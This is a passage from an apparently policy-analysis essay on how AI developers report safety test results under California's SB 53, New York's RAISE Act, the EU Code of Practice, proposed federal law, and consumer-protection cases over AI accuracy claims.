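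The good-faith exception might not settle a case like this, because it applies to misleading statements and SB 53 treats a failure to follow the framework as a separate violation. If a court thought the framework plainly required the safeguards, OpenAI might still be liable for not following it, even if its sincere belief that it had complied protected its statements.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit, settlement or official finding appears to have followed, which could mean that the office found nothing wrong, is still investigating, or never opened a case. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

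### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendments brought the law close to SB 53. The original law would have required an annual independent audit and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed both provisions and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

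New York's RAISE Act requires nearly the same report as California's law. A system card can satisfy this requirement too, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

The most promising difference between the New York and California laws is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", while California's law gives no regulator comparable power. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to dealing with companies that calculate their own figures. It could, for example, require every developer to state how many attempts an attack success rate is based on.

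The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for much more. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, a developer of one of the most capable models sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report before releasing the model in the EU.

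The report has to include all test results relevant to the most serious risks. It explains how the developer ran and scored each test and how it drew out the model's best performance. It also compares the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where that makes sense. The developer adds at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU model report |
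|---|---|---|---|
| Defined metric | No | No, but the regulator could add one | No, but the developer describes its tests and scoring |
| Baseline | Only within the definition of catastrophic risk | Same | Human scores where applicable, and other versions of the model |
| Reconciliation | No | No | Partly, through comparisons across test settings |
| Outside check | Developer says how far evaluators took part | Same | Usually required, with exceptions |
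| Main reader | The public | The public | The AI Office |

The EU report would address several of the faults that Reed and colleagues found in system cards, such as the lack of human scores and sample questions. Its comparison across test settings could show that a score rose from 63% to 99.9% because of the setup. But each developer still chooses its own tests, and outsiders may never see the comparison. Although this report is the most useful of the three, it is also the least public, because the code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

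The EU can also impose larger fines. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose these fines was due to begin in August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

### Will federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, SB 53 was in force. Congress hadn't passed a law to override it, and no court appears to have blocked it. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the remaining choices.

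Members of Congress have proposed several replacements. A House draft from June would displace state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure rules (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

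The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, would be the most relevant to system cards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require model cards and independent audits, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. The bill would restore the audit requirement that California and New York took out. But if Congress also overrode New York's law, it could eliminate the power to write reporting rules under that law before anyone had used it.

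*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

### Two cases about an accuracy figure

Consumer protection agencies have already taken action over numbers that AI companies published about their products. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is false information that an AI model makes up. The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a fine.

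A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. Even if reviewers checked 100,000 summaries and found no severe hallucinations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that it was below 1 in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. They would also have to recognize every severe error, using a category the company defined itself.

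Under the settlement, Pieces could use such a metric in future marketing if it either disclosed what the metric meant and how the company calculated it, or hired an independent auditor and kept its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. Those terms would suit a system card well because they don't require an official benchmark and they let a company keep its methods secret by using an auditor. However, they apply only to Pieces and last five years.

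In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content, barely better than guessing if half the samples are AI-written. The FTC alleged that Workado had claimed the tool was developed on a wide range of material, such as blog posts, when the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing.

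The gap between 98% and 53% probably depended heavily on the kind of text, since a detector can work well on academic abstracts and badly on blog posts. Workado's alleged fault was selling the tool for uses that its evidence didn't cover. A developer would make a similar mistake if it tested a model's resistance to attacks only in English and then advertised the result to customers who work in other languages. The argument that Rigel's investors lost was different because it concerned combined totals.

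### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's final order against Workado bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. All advertisers have a similar duty, called substantiation, which the FTC developed in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. They must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it.

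If a company advertises a level of support for a claim, such as "tests prove", it needs at least that much. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is needed by considering the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. A company therefore needs stronger evidence to claim that its AI is safe for medical use than to claim that it writes good poems.

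The FTC's substantiation rule corrects the incentive that securities law gives developers not to test thoroughly. If a developer tells customers that its model withstands determined attackers but has never tested repeated attempts, the missing test is itself a problem under the rule. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, or even that the claim is false.

The rule has limits. A launch post is plainly advertising, but a developer could argue that a technical system card isn't. The rule also covers only claims that are likely to affect customers' decisions. A hospital would care how easily attackers can hijack a model that reads patient records, but might not care whether the model could help someone else make a weapon. SB 53 covers the weapons claim and the FTC can cover the hijacking claim, so together they cover more safety numbers than either would alone.

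The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first ordinary deceptive claim, though it can seek penalties of over $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks an FTC order. A developer could therefore publish one unsupported number and face little more than bad publicity.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida is using consumer protection law much more broadly. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe, including for teenagers, while knowing that it was dangerous. It also alleges that the advertisements it describes didn't disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The state is suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally as well.

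Many of the statements Florida quotes are general, such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", which a court might well dismiss as puffery under securities law. The state may have a stronger argument about assurances to parents, who are less able than professional investors to judge such claims and have more reason to rely on them.

The complaint also quotes OpenAI's July 2025 claim that its ChatGPT agent surpassed human performance on realistic data science tasks "by a significant margin", which someone could check against test data. To challenge that claim, Florida would need to ask who the humans were, how long they had, and whether the tasks resembled customers' work.

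Florida instead cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. The study is relevant to whether ChatGPT is generally reliable, but it is very weak evidence of how well ChatGPT does data science. The 45% figure also combines results from several companies' chatbots, so it isn't ChatGPT's own error rate.

### Amodei's outline for a federal law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Amodei also argues, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for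 harm it causes. A company that published a complete system card could therefore still be sued.

California already requires a summary of risk assessments, so the main additions for reporting would be audits and embedded evaluators. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, gave more detail on outside review in an earlier proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of those reports and of the developer's evaluations. Readers would then see an outsider's opinion of the evidence as well as the developer's summary.

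Embedded evaluators could help catch omissions, which are harder for an outsider to spot. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's September essay on the limits of Anthropic's own model cards and risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with access similar to an employee's might learn that attackers succeeded 15% of the time within ten tries, even if the card gave only the single-attempt rate. The law would also have to let the evaluator publish that figure, or at least report it to a regulator.

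Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so a legal requirement to use them would probably cost it less than it would cost some of its competitors. The details of such a requirement therefore deserve close scrutiny, though it would be odd to reject a useful rule because one company already follows it.

The speed limit could make reporting harder. Regulators would need a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research, and a developer close to the limit would want it to be low. Anthropic's own threshold is two years of progress in one year, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. If crossing 2.0 forced a developer to slow down, the method of calculation could matter more than anything else in its risk report.

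None of the five principles covers a common format for results. A buyer couldn't compare two developers' attack success rates if one developer counted single attempts and the other allowed ten tries, even if auditors had confirmed both rates.
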